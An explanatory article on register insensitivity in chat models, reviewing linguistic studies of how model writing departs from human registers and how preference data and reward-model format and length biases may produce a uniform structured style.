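# Why chat models use the same style everywhere: register insensitivity and preference data

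## Register and preference training explained

Chat models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are language models trained to answer people in conversation. Their answers often look alike whatever the occasion, with a heading or two, a list with bold labels, and dense, rather formal sentences. People change their grammar, tone and layout to suit the situation, mostly without noticing, and linguists call the resulting varieties of language "registers". Explaining why chat models make fewer of these changes involves both language and how companies train the models.

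In an invented but ordinary case, a man's father has died, and a colleague asks a chat model for a short condolence note to send him. A fitting note would be a few plain sentences: "Dear Tom, I was so sorry to hear about your dad. I know how close you were. Please don't worry about the Leeds project, we'll look after it, and if you'd like some company I'm around." The model instead writes a heading, "Message of Condolence", above three bullet points with the bold labels "Expression of Sympathy", "Acknowledgement of Loss" and "Offer of Support". The last bullet reads "Please accept my assurance of continued support during this difficult period of bereavement." The note covers what it should and nothing in it is false, but the colleague couldn't send it, because both the layout and the grammar are wrong for the occasion. These two faults need separate treatment because a model can have either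 without the other.

### Register, genre and style

The linguists Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define a register as a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use, including its communicative purposes. Describing a register means describing the situation, then the words and structures common in it, and then how those features suit the situation. Friends in conversation say "I" and "you" and ask questions because they are together and want a reply. These features are rare in news reports because a reporter addresses nobody in particular and her own feelings are usually irrelevant.

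Very few registers have a unique feature. Conversation and news reports both contain nouns and pronouns, but conversation has a higher proportion of pronouns and news reports have a higher proportion of nouns. Identifying a text's register or describing a register therefore requires counting features over a sample, because a single word or text is not enough evidence. Registers can be broad, like academic prose, or narrow, like the methods sections of experimental medical papers. A condolence note to a colleague is a narrow register between the personal letter and the professional letter.

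Genre and style, for Biber and Conrad, are different ways of looking at the same texts. Genre concerns the conventions that make a text complete, which may appear only once, often at the beginning or the end: "Dear Tom" and the signature belong here. Style resembles register in that its features recur throughout a text, but function does not explain them. They reflect the taste of an author or a period. If Tom's colleague likes short sentences and uses them in everything she writes, that is her style. By these definitions, a chat model that put the same heavy noun phrases into letters, recipes and reports would have a style where it ought to have registers. (Research on language models mostly uses "style" more loosely, for anything in a text other than its content.)

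### From 67 features to six dimensions

Biber published a method for measuring register in 1988, and researchers now apply it to language models. *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation* (Biber and Egbert, 2024) describes the method. Biber used two collections of English texts, one covering 15 written registers and the other 6 spoken ones. A program counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in each text, such as past-tense verbs, contractions, prepositions and word length. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding quantities that vary together, then reduced the 67 counts to a few groups. For instance, texts with many contractions also tend to have many second-person pronouns and few long words. Biber assumed that features occur together because they serve related purposes, worked out the purpose of each group, and called the groups dimensions.

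A text's score on a dimension is a sum. For each feature, the analyst works out how many standard deviations the text lies above or below the average of the whole corpus; call this number $z$. The score adds up the $z$ values of the features on the positive side of the dimension, $P$, and subtracts those on the negative side, $N$:

$$D = \sum_{i \in P} z_i - \sum_{j \in N} z_j$$

The signs carry no judgement. They mark two groups of features that avoid each other, so that a text rich in one is usually poor in the other. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, who used the method on seven open models, list the features behind each dimension. The main ones are these:

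| Dimension | Common at the high end | Common at the low end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved or informational | verbs of thinking and feeling, contractions, "I" and "you", present tense | nouns, long words, prepositions, adjectives before nouns |
| 2. Narrative or non-narrative | past tense, third-person pronouns, verbs of saying | present tense, adjectives before nouns |
| 3. Explicit or situation-dependent reference | relative clauses with "who" or "which", nouns made from verbs | adverbs of time and place |
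| 4. Overt persuasion | infinitives, "will" and "must", "if" clauses | no defining features |
| 5. Abstract information | passives, linking words such as "therefore" | no defining features |
| 6. Elaboration in real time | "that" clauses after verbs, "this" and "those" | no defining features |

Dimension 1 matters most for chat models. Here is an invented message from its involved end:

> I think we've got a problem with the boiler. It's making that noise again and I don't know why, because the guy said he'd fixed it last week. Can you ring him? I really don't want us to lose the heating this weekend.

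And here is much the same content from the informational end:

> Recurrence of the abnormal boiler noise after last week's repair indicates an unresolved mechanical fault. Immediate contact with the heating contractor is advisable, given the risk of a complete loss of heating over the coming weekend.

The message to a housemate has ten pronouns, five contractions and seven nouns in 43 words. The rewritten version has thirteen nouns and no pronouns or contractions in 36 words. Either could be right, because a housemate would find the formal version bizarre and the chatty one would be unacceptable in a surveyor's report.

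Average scores for different registers vary widely on this scale. In the 1988 results that Biber and Egbert reproduce, face-to-face conversation scores about 35, personal letters about 20, professional letters slightly below zero, academic prose about −15, and official documents lower still. Differences between registers account for 84 percent of the variation in these scores. Tom's note belongs somewhere between the two kinds of letter, but "My assurance of continued support during this difficult period of bereavement" has the grammar of an official document.

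### Offset, range and layout

Complaints that chat models "all sound the same" run together several different faults. Two of them show up clearly in a simple equation. Let $h_r$ be the average human score in register $r$ on some dimension, and $m_r$ the model's average in the same register, and suppose that

$$m_r = a + b\,h_r$$

If $b = 1$ and $a$ is not zero, the model has a constant offset. It differs from people by the same amount in every situation, so its letters differ from its reports as much as people's do. If $b$ is less than 1, the model has a compressed range, and its letters and reports differ less than people's do. At $b = 0$, the situation makes no difference. The human column below uses Biber's approximate averages for dimension 1, and the numbers in both model columns are invented.

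| Register | People | Constant offset ($a=-10$, $b=1$) | Compressed range ($a=-12$, $b=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 35 | 25 | −5 |
| Personal letters | 20 | 10 | −8 |
| Academic prose | −15 | −25 | −15 |

A test on academic prose alone would penalize the model with the offset but find no fault in the compressed one. Only a comparison across several registers can tell the two faults apart. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested ChatGPT-3.5, now a historical model, for both. They found that its writing differs from people's regardless of register and that it varies less between registers than people's does.

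Averaging over registers can also hide a loss of stylistic range. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) scores a model on each dimension by its average difference from human continuations of the same texts. This measures offset well, but a model that was too informational in letters and too involved in official documents could average zero while varying little between registers. The benchmark guards against this by plotting individual texts as well. In one plot, a group of texts by an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 clusters near −30 on dimension 1. A model can also have both an offset and a narrow range. In *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one model continued stories from *The New Yorker* and two less literary sources. On the paper's measure of stylistic distance, human continuations from different sources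 were up to 0.61 apart, while those of the fully trained model were at most 0.01 apart. The model's continuations were also some distance from the human writing.

Findings about grammar don't directly show how models use layout. None of Biber's 67 features counts headings, bullets or bold text, and Nieth and colleagues replaced the line breaks in the human texts they took from the web with spaces before analysing them. Findings about layout don't directly show how models use grammar either, since bullet points can contain warm, chatty sentences and an unbroken paragraph can be formal and impersonal.

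Register insensitivity means changing one's writing less than the situation calls for. A compressed range fits this definition, but a constant offset does not, since a writer who carries one odd habit into every text can still shift fully between the style of a letter and that of a report. The same test applies to layout as to grammar. A model's layout is insensitive to register if it puts bullet points into condolence notes and project plans at similar rates, whereas a single misplaced list might be an accident.

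### How training shapes an answer

Companies build a chat model in stages, and a uniform style can enter at each one. The first stage produces a base model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. That text includes forum quarrels, obituaries and tax guidance, so the model must learn their registers to predict it well. But a base model only continues text and has no consistent way of answering requests. Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of human texts, and the base models continued them. The models trained to follow instructions tended to treat the passage as a problem to solve, summarising or rating it, until a prompt told them to continue.

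In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to predict the answers token by token. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert recalls in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on this kind of training, that early SFT relied heavily on answers that people had carefully written. The datasets are now large. Nieth and colleagues give about 4 million examples for the open model Apertus and more than 10 million for Llama 3.3. If most of the examples share one layout, the model will already use that layout before it is trained on comparisons between answers.

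Next, a labeller compares two answers to the same request and chooses one, often on a graded scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers usually reduce this to a preference pair, with one answer chosen and one rejected. The approach is based on the observation that judging an answer is far easier than writing one. Many teams use a language model as the labeller because human labels are expensive. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be good, only better than the alternative shown, and that developers prefer to generate both answers with the model they are training or a closely related one. If that model puts headings on everything, both versions of Tom's note will have them, and whichever the labeller picks, the pair will contain no evidence that a plain note would have been better.

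Developers then train a reward model on the pairs. It takes a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls the backbone of reward modelling. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same request, it turns the gap between their scores, $d$, into the probability that a labeller prefers the first:

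$$d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \Pr(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores a structured answer at 2.0 and a plain one at 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) = 1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$, so the formula predicts that labellers will choose the structured answer 69 percent of the time. Scores of 7.0 and 6.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit those choices as well as possible.

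That one number has to reflect everything that influenced the labeller, which on Lambert's list includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length. Because $r$ depends on the request $x$ as well as the response $y$, a reward model could learn to reward bullet points in a packing list and penalise them in a condolence note. Whether real reward models do this is an empirical question. One way they can fail is format bias, where a response scores higher because of its layout even though the content is unchanged.

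In the last step the developers train the chat model to earn high scores. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected, in deliberately small steps. A penalty keeps the model close to the version it started from. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting version, the aim is to maximise

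$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where KL measures how far the two have drifted apart and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same aim without a separate reward model. It puts $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ in the place of $r(x,y)$ in the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the chat model to the preference pairs directly. Developers used DPO, alone or with an added term, for four of the seven models that Nieth and colleagues tested.

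This step can turn a mild preference into something close to a rule. The mathematically best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model was equally likely to write either of the two earlier answers, whose rewards differ by 0.8, then with $\beta = 1$ the structured answer would get 69 percent of the probability, in line with the labellers' preferences. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, the odds in its favour become $e^{8}$, or nearly 3,000 to 1. Real training stops short of the best solution, so this figure indicates only the direction of the effect. Still, the model could end up hardly ever writing the plain answer, even though labellers preferred it almost a third of the time.

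### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations for the uniform style. The first is that the reward model overvalues layout and length compared with what people want, and the chat model learns this error. The second is that the reward model makes little error, because readers who compare answers do tend to like the structured one. The third is that the model picks up the style before preference training, from example answers or from the base model's training text. The fourth is that chat models can write in many registers but default to one because typical requests and instructions don't specify another.

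## How far chat models depart from human writing in each register

All four explanations depend on chat models varying their writing less across registers than people do. To test this, linguists collect human texts from several registers, have models write matching texts, and count the same features in both. The results leave little doubt that the grammar of chat models differs from people's. It is harder to establish that models vary less, because a model can differ greatly from human writing either by shifting a feature by a similar amount in every register or by varying it less between registers.

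The two faults produce different patterns of error. Subtracting $h_r$ from both sides of the earlier equation gives the model's error in each register:

$$m_r - h_r = a + (b-1)\,h_r$$

If $b = 1$, the error is $a$ in every register. If $b$ is less than 1, the error changes with the human score, and a model can score too high in registers where people score low and too low where people score high.

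### Continuing a human text

The easiest test for a model is to continue a text someone else has started. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used 12,000 English texts from six genres: academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, film and television scripts, and spoken word such as podcast transcripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. They gave a model the first passage, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage. Nieth and colleagues call this explicit register conditioning. The sample already shows the right features, and the model only has to maintain them.

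The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3, a small and a large one, each as a base model and after instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow requests). Some refused or wrote too little, which left 8,290 texts with a usable continuation from all six. GPT-4o differed from people most visibly in these features:

| Feature | Invented example | GPT-4o's rate, with people at 1 |
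|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Leaning on the rail, she watched the boats" | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he won surprised everyone" | 2.6 |
| Nominalisation | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "the causes and consequences" | 1.9 |
| Passive without "by" | "The window was broken" | about 0.5 |

The first four features make writing dense. A participial clause adds a second action without a new subject or tensed verb, and a nominalisation turns a whole event into a noun. Llama 3 offers rough evidence that the habit comes from tuning. Its base versions used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions, which share the same pretraining, departed from human rates much as GPT-4o did. Size made little difference, as the 70-billion-parameter models generally had the same oddities as the 8-billion-parameter ones.

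Reinhart and colleagues then trained a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, to identify the source of a text from 66 of these features. It was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing among the seven possible sources. Most of its mistakes were between the small and large versions of one model, and it misclassified only 4.2 percent of the models' texts as human. In distinguishing human writing from a single model's, it was typically 93 to 98 percent accurate, even when it was trained on one collection of texts and tested on another. A simpler classifier was about as accurate on the tuned models but only around 75 percent accurate on the base models, whose writing is harder to tell from people's.

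The feature rates pool all six genres, so they are strong evidence that the models differ from human writers but weak evidence that they write the same way in every genre. A rate 5.3 times the human one could come from a model that uses about five times as many participial clauses as humans do in each genre, which would preserve the contrasts between genres. It could equally come from a model that uses the same number of participial clauses in everything. The vocabulary findings are better evidence of uniformity, because they suggest that the models lose a contrast between genres that human writers maintain. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of GPT-4o's continuations and "amidst" in 27 percent. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are unremarkable in fiction but conspicuous elsewhere, and that the models used them across many genres.

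### A benchmark in English and Czech

The benchmark by Milička and colleagues, which also uses continuations, allows for the fact that people's own writing drifts. In their English corpus, the second part of a human text was on average 1.5 points less involved than the first. Their score for each dimension $d$ sets the model's error against this natural movement. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the scores of the first and second parts of a human text, and $m$ the score of the model's continuation. Then

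$$s_d = \frac{\text{average of } (h_2 - m)}{\text{standard error of } (h_2 - h_1)}$$

and the overall score of a model is the length of the vector of these shifts, $\sqrt{\sum_d s_d^2}$.

The score's denominator is a standard error, which shrinks as the number of texts grows. Suppose the difference between the two parts of a text has a standard deviation of 10 points across a corpus of 400 texts. The standard error is then $10/\sqrt{400} = 0.5$, so a model that misses by 5 points on average gets a score of 10, although 5 points is only half a standard deviation. The scores are good for ranking models on the same corpus, but a score of 40 does not mean that the gap is forty times as wide as the usual difference between texts.

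In English, nearly all of the 16 models shifted towards explicit reference (dimension 3), many of them very strongly. Explicit writing identifies things in full ("the clinic that she had visited in March"), whereas situation-dependent writing relies on a time and place that the reader already knows ("there", "yesterday"). Most models also shifted towards informational writing (dimension 1) and away from abstract writing (dimension 5). They reproduced narrative style (dimension 2) and real-time elaboration (dimension 6) fairly well.

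Base models did better here too. OpenAI's base model davinci-002 stayed close to people on dimension 3, where most other models did not. The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 had the best overall score, and its average shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of a human text. So a language model without post-training can continue a sample in a human style almost as consistently as a human writer. The randomness of the sampling had no systematic effect, so the usual settings for generating text are unlikely to be the cause.

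The chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo can be compared with a version that simply completes text, though OpenAI had already given the latter some training on human feedback. On dimensions 1 and 2, the two versions differed mostly in fiction, including humour, mystery and romance, and hardly at all in press and academic texts. The shift was therefore not the same in every register, but this doesn't show that the registers became more alike. Fiction already lies at the opposite end of these scales from informational writing, and Milička and colleagues write that it became "even more skewed". This suggests that the chat version exaggerated the style of stories and widened the gap between stories and news. GPT-4.5 exaggerated in a similar way when it continued a plain memoir about hope, calling hope "brave, grounding, life-giving".

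The other comparison changed only the system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. GPT-3.5 Turbo shifted a good deal further with the long prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023 than with a one-line instruction, and by a similar amount in every type of text. Because this is close to a pure offset, a user would probably notice that the writing had changed, but the contrasts between genres would remain.

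The Czech results were worse. Milička and colleagues used eight separate dimensions, developed for Czech from 137 features, and some models missed the human style on all eight, while no model missed it on every dimension in English. The best Czech score, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, a level that even the worst models in English barely exceeded. The scores are not strictly comparable, because adding two dimensions of similar size lengthens the vector by about 15 percent, but the gap is much larger than that. The most likely reason is that models are trained on far less Czech than English. The study doesn't show whether instruction tuning does the same damage in Czech, because the researchers found no base model that worked properly in the language.

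### Describing the situation instead

The colleague who wants a condolence note for Tom will describe the situation and leave the model to work out the style, rather than paste in 500 words of somebody else's condolences. Nieth and colleagues tested models with requests of this kind, an approach they call implicit register conditioning. They took human texts from five registers and used each text's background details to write a request. For a conversation, these details included the speakers' ages, their relationship and the place. For the introduction to a research paper, they were the title and abstract. The other three registers were how-to articles from wikiHow, stories from an online forum and BBC news reports. Seven open models each wrote 600 texts per register, each about 400 words long.

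To compare the two sets of texts, the researchers used a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Each text becomes a point in a space with 67 coordinates, one for each of Biber's features, so the human texts form one cloud of points and the model's texts another. MMD then asks whether texts from the same cloud resemble each other more than texts from different clouds do. Writing $x$ for human texts, $y$ for the model's texts, and a bar for the average over all pairs,

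$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where $k$ measures similarity, from nearly 0 for very different texts to 1 for identical ones. If the average similarity is 0.60 among the human texts, 0.70 among the model's and 0.55 between the two groups, the result is $0.60 + 0.70 - 1.10 = 0.20$. If the clouds coincide, it is zero.

This measure is useful because it responds to the whole spread of the texts. A model that wrote the average human news report 600 times would match human texts on the mean of every feature and still score badly. But the measure has no obvious unit, so it needs a baseline. Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate samples of human texts from the same register and measured the distance between them. The upper limit of these distances was about 0.0025 in every register. All seven models exceeded it in all five registers,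 by so much that the human baseline is too small to see on the same plot.

The models had the most trouble matching humans in conversation. Their distance from human texts generally exceeded the human baseline by many times as much as it did in wikiHow, and a classifier told human and model texts apart with 98.8 percent accuracy in conversation, against 92.0 percent in wikiHow. On dimension 1, all seven models were less involved than the real speakers. They also used more constructions like "the person to whom I spoke", which few people say aloud.

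A compressed range would produce this result, because conversation is at the far involved end of the scale, where a model that stays near the informational end differs most from human texts. But part of the gap may come from the difference between writing and speech, which isn't specific to chat models. The human texts are transcripts of people talking without time to plan, while the models had to write a dialogue. A playwright given the same instructions would also miss many features of real speech, but the study did not ask any human writers to do the task.

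Including one to three human texts from the same register in the request moved some models closer to human writing. None came within the human range, and the improvement was mostly minor, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which improved a great deal in stories and news. In conversation, that model did better with one example than with two or three. Rewording the request changed the models' distances from human writing but not their order, though the researchers tested this only in conversation. These results don't show whether the models misidentified the situation or identified the fitting style but didn't use it.

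### Newer models

Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced many of them. Two studies from 2026 ask whether later models write more like people. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared base models from 2023 with a later generation of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. Each model received a headline from *The New York Times* and the first three words of the article, and wrote the opening paragraph. The researchers analysed every sentence with a detailed computer grammar of English and measured the variety of constructions with the Shannon index, which ecologists use for the variety of species:

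$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of construction $i$. A text that used ten constructions equally often would score 2.30. If one construction made up 91 percent and the other nine made up 1 percent each, the score would be 0.50.

The journalists' writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, and they used a wider variety of constructions than any model. The later models used a narrower variety than the earlier ones. The variety of types of word fell more sharply, though the 2023 models had used a wider variety than the journalists. Short sentences also almost disappeared from the models' writing, with 1 to 4 percent of the later models' sentences having 15 words or fewer (counting punctuation), compared with about a third of the newspaper's.

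Instruction tuning is a plausible cause, but the models compared also differed in other ways. The instruction-tuned models were newer than the base models and mostly came from different families. They were also told to write as professional journalists and produce a single paragraph of several sentences, while the base models just continued the text. More importantly, the study covers only news, so it can't show how much the models vary between registers. A model could write very predictable news and very predictable letters that were nothing like each other. Nieth and colleagues found that the models' texts differed among themselves less than human texts did in four of their five registers, but this too measures variety within registers rather than between them.

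The best evidence for current models comes from *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, in which Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) examined nine recent models (four versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5). Each model held ten casual conversations with a simulated user, looked for bugs in five software projects, and wrote 70 essays on school assignments. The researchers counted features that psychologists of language associate with slow or difficult reading, including three or more nouns in a row, relative clauses without "that" ("the job you hate"), long distances between related words, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things ("this asymmetry bites").

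In essays, all nine models used more rare word combinations and more inanimate subjects than good student writers did. In conversation, most of them also had longer distances between related words, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that". But the benchmark for conversation was film subtitles, and film characters seldom give long explanations of topics such as mortgages or sunsets, so some of that gap must come from the difference in register between the two kinds of talk.

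Clark and colleagues therefore added a comparison that needs no human text. They machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning and replaces unusual wording with common wording. If a feature became rarer, the model had used it where an ordinary alternative existed. Most of the difficult features became rarer in conversation and coding. Translation tends to make the wording of any text more common, but it barely changed the rarity of word combinations in text from the older Llama models, so this tendency alone doesn't explain the result. Within the open Olmo 3 family, the effects were larger in the instruction-tuned version than in the base model, and largest in the version trained to reason.

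The departures were smaller overall in essays than in conversation or coding. A narrow range of styles centred on formal prose would produce this pattern. The number of turns may also explain it, because the researchers suspect that long exchanges encourage terse writing, and their essays took only one turn. The trend is also mixed, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficulty, and eight of those differences were hard to attribute to chance.

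Clark and colleagues also propose a cause beyond the four explanations. Companies now train models heavily on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer and the text doesn't have to be readable. If the training also discourages long answers, a model may learn to use fewer words wherever it can. To test this, they trained a small Qwen model to turn event descriptions into sentences, with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each token. If two sentences are equally correct but one is a token shorter, the mathematically optimal solution multiplies the odds of the shorter one by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the strongest settings, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.04$, the factor is about 12.

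With no penalty for drift, the trained models left out an optional "that" more than 98 percent of the time under every brevity penalty. They also began to drop it in phrases such as "sure that", which were not in the training. The change spread to only one of four unrelated constructions. The experiment shows that pressure for brevity can alter grammar without anyone intending it. Because it used a small model and one artificial task, it does not show that this happened to Claude or GPT-5.6.

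Like the studies that use Biber's features, these two measure grammar and vocabulary, not layout. Clark and colleagues removed the markup for emphasis and excluded the essays' section headings from their sentence measures. Gude and colleagues told the tuned models not to use bullet points.

### Which results show a compressed range?

The equation for the error suggests checking whether features are wrong in the same direction in every register, and some are. In the texts that Nieth and colleagues collected, the models used longer words than people in all five registers and, with few exceptions, more nominalisations and participial clauses. An offset alone can explain these results, although the size of the error may still vary.

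Ordinary nouns, which exclude nominalisations, show a different pattern. The models used more of them than people do in conversation, stories and how-to articles, and fewer in academic writing. People use few nouns in conversation and many in research papers, so the models erred towards the middle at both ends, as we would expect if their range were compressed. However, the models' extra nominalisations may have replaced some ordinary nouns in the academic texts. On dimension 2, six of the seven models wrote academic introductions that were more narrative than real ones, but their stories were not consistently less narrative than people's, so the compression appears at only one end.

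The two faults that Dentella and colleagues found in ChatGPT-3.5 were on different dimensions. They compared 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with the model's texts on the same topics, and derived new dimensions from the results. On a dimension of information density, the students' essays were much less dense than the encyclopedia entries, but ChatGPT's essays and entries both resembled the human entries, so the contrast between registers had almost gone. Another dimension set nominalisations and phrases joined by "and" against adverbs and passives. All of ChatGPT's texts differed from all the human ones on this dimension, and neither group varied much between essays and entries, so the fault was an offset that was similar in both registers.

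The slope $b$ evidently also varies with the wording of the request, even for the same model. The researchers also compared the frequencies of 27 common grammatical words, such as "the" and "not". With one wording, they could not tell ChatGPT's essays from its encyclopedia entries on either of their two main measures. With another, the two differed clearly on the first measure, but less than the human texts did.

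Fiction gives the most extreme example of compression. Li and colleagues' fully trained model wrote in nearly the same style for three very different sources. Stories from *The New Yorker*, which were furthest from the model's usual style, lost the most stylistically. With a small $b$, the error grows with the distance between the human text and the model's usual style, so literary fiction should lose more than amateur stories that were already close to that style. The study's measure of style comes from a neural network and can't be broken down into grammatical features, but the pattern is hard to explain as an offset.

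A different kind of test varies how the user writes. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote 287 requests and gave models each one in standard, informal and formal English, among other varieties. They counted the features of a variety in the replies, ignoring wording that a reply had copied from the request, and calculated a convergence ratio:

$$\text{convergence} = \frac{\text{difference between the replies}}{\text{difference between the requests}}$$

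A ratio of 1 means that the replies to an informal request and its standard version differ as much as the requests themselves, and a ratio of 0 means that the user's style makes no difference to the replies. The ratio serves much the same purpose as $b$, but uses the user's own style in place of the human average for a register.

The preference stage of training lowered convergence towards informal English in all ten of the open model families that Kou and colleagues followed from stage to stage. After that stage, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.009 for informal requests and 0.141 for formal ones. Five chatbots in public use scored at most 0.053 for informal English. Both OLMo 2 scores are low, but these models still become somewhat more formal with a formal user, while barely becoming more casual with an informal one. That would fit a range cut off mainly at the casual end, which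 is also where Nieth and colleagues found the largest distances. Low convergence is a fault only where the situation calls for more, since people don't always mirror each other either, and a casual question about tax may deserve a careful answer.

### One AI style or several?

The ranking of models by closeness to human writing changes with the register, so they don't all write in the same style. In the tests by Nieth and colleagues, the Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in academic writing and how-to articles. The models also made different errors in each register, overusing past participle clauses in stories, split infinitives in academic writing and "that" clauses as subjects in news. A classifier trained on all registers together was right 88.1 percent of the time, less often than any of the five trained on a single register,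 so the signs of model writing evidently differ somewhat between registers.

Models also differ from each other. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people, while every version of Llama 3 used them less often. The reverse was true of clauses joined by words such as "and". In both their study and that of Nieth and colleagues, large and small models from one family resembled each other. Milička and colleagues, by contrast, found that models from the same company usually did not group together. The results probably differ because Milička's team compared successive products, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while the other two studies mostly compared sizes within one release. In a companion paper, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), Milička and his co-authors conclude that there is no single "AI language", since each model differs from human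 writing in its own way, both overall and in particular genres.

A model can write letters and reports in much the same way and still write differently from its competitors. But most tuned models tend to write dense prose full of nouns, whichever company made them. An explanation of the uniform style has to account for this shared tendency, so it must involve something the companies have in common despite their different data and methods.

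## The view that biased reward models cause the uniform style

Preference training is an obvious candidate for a cause that competing companies share. Lambert notes that new teams often use reward models that others have trained, so a fault in a few popular datasets could affect many chat models.

On this view, labellers choose structured, thorough-looking answers a little too often, the reward model learns from them that structure is good in general, and further training turns this mild preference into the chat model's usual style. Experiments on layout support most of this account. The weakest part is the claim that the reward model learns a general preference, because its input includes the request and it could learn which requests call for lists.

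### How labellers compare answers

Labellers usually see the two answers side by side, as do users of Arena, a public website for comparing chat models. Arena users write the requests themselves and can also declare a tie.

This arrangement probably gives an advantage to answers that look thorough. A labeller comparing a list with a paragraph can see at a glance how many points the list makes, but has to read the paragraph to count its points. Paid labellers also usually don't have to use the answer. Someone judging two notes for Tom will never send one, and may reasonably check only that the note expresses sympathy, acknowledges the loss and offers help, which is easy when those parts have bold labels. Lambert mentions that it is an open question whether the person who wrote a request should also judge the answers, since that person may reward flattery. But a labeller who didn't write the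 request is further from the situation it came from.

Judging requests one at a time also hides uniformity. A heading may well improve a single answer, even if readers could tire of seeing headings on every answer. In an ordinary comparison, labellers don't see the model's answers to other requests, so their labels can't penalise it for always using the same layout.

Arena users give a general verdict, whereas paid labellers, according to Lambert, follow detailed instructions that set priorities and cover edge cases, so vague instructions can't explain the bias in every dataset. Lambert argues that some biases fall outside the criteria anyone thinks to write down, though he adds that wordiness and formatting habits are easier to detect and correct than flattery.

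Lambert also lists "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an answer has too much influence on the choice. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in reward models in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They trained reward models on only the first part of each answer in a preference dataset, then tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known winners. A model trained on whole answers was right 75.85 percent of the time, compared with 76.35 percent for one trained on the first 40 percent of each answer. Accuracy fell to 69.92 percent when only the first quarter remained. The first part of an answer would normally include a heading and the start of a list, so a reward model could be relying on them. But it may also include the substance, since many answers give their conclusion in the first sentence.

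### Length, bold text and lists

Length was the first of these biases to become widely known. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues investigated it in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) cites that work for a correlation between answer length and labellers' choices in preference datasets. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites it for the resulting bias in reward models, which often give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are.

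The fullest study of layout is *From Lists to Emojis*, by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025). They first counted patterns in the answers that labellers preferred and rejected in four comparison datasets. UltraFeedback's answers come from a range of language models, AlpacaEval compares models with GPT-4, and RLHFlow combines several public datasets, including UltraFeedback. Each cell below gives the figure for preferred answers first.

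| Comparisons | Labeller | Average words | With bold text | With a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | people | 192 / 160 | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% |
| RLHFlow | mixed | 167 / 140 | 2.4% / 1.7% | 15.0% / 10.8% |

The preferred answers are longer and more structured in every row. This does not prove that voters chose them for their layout, because longer answers have more room for lists, and better models may happen to use more bold text.

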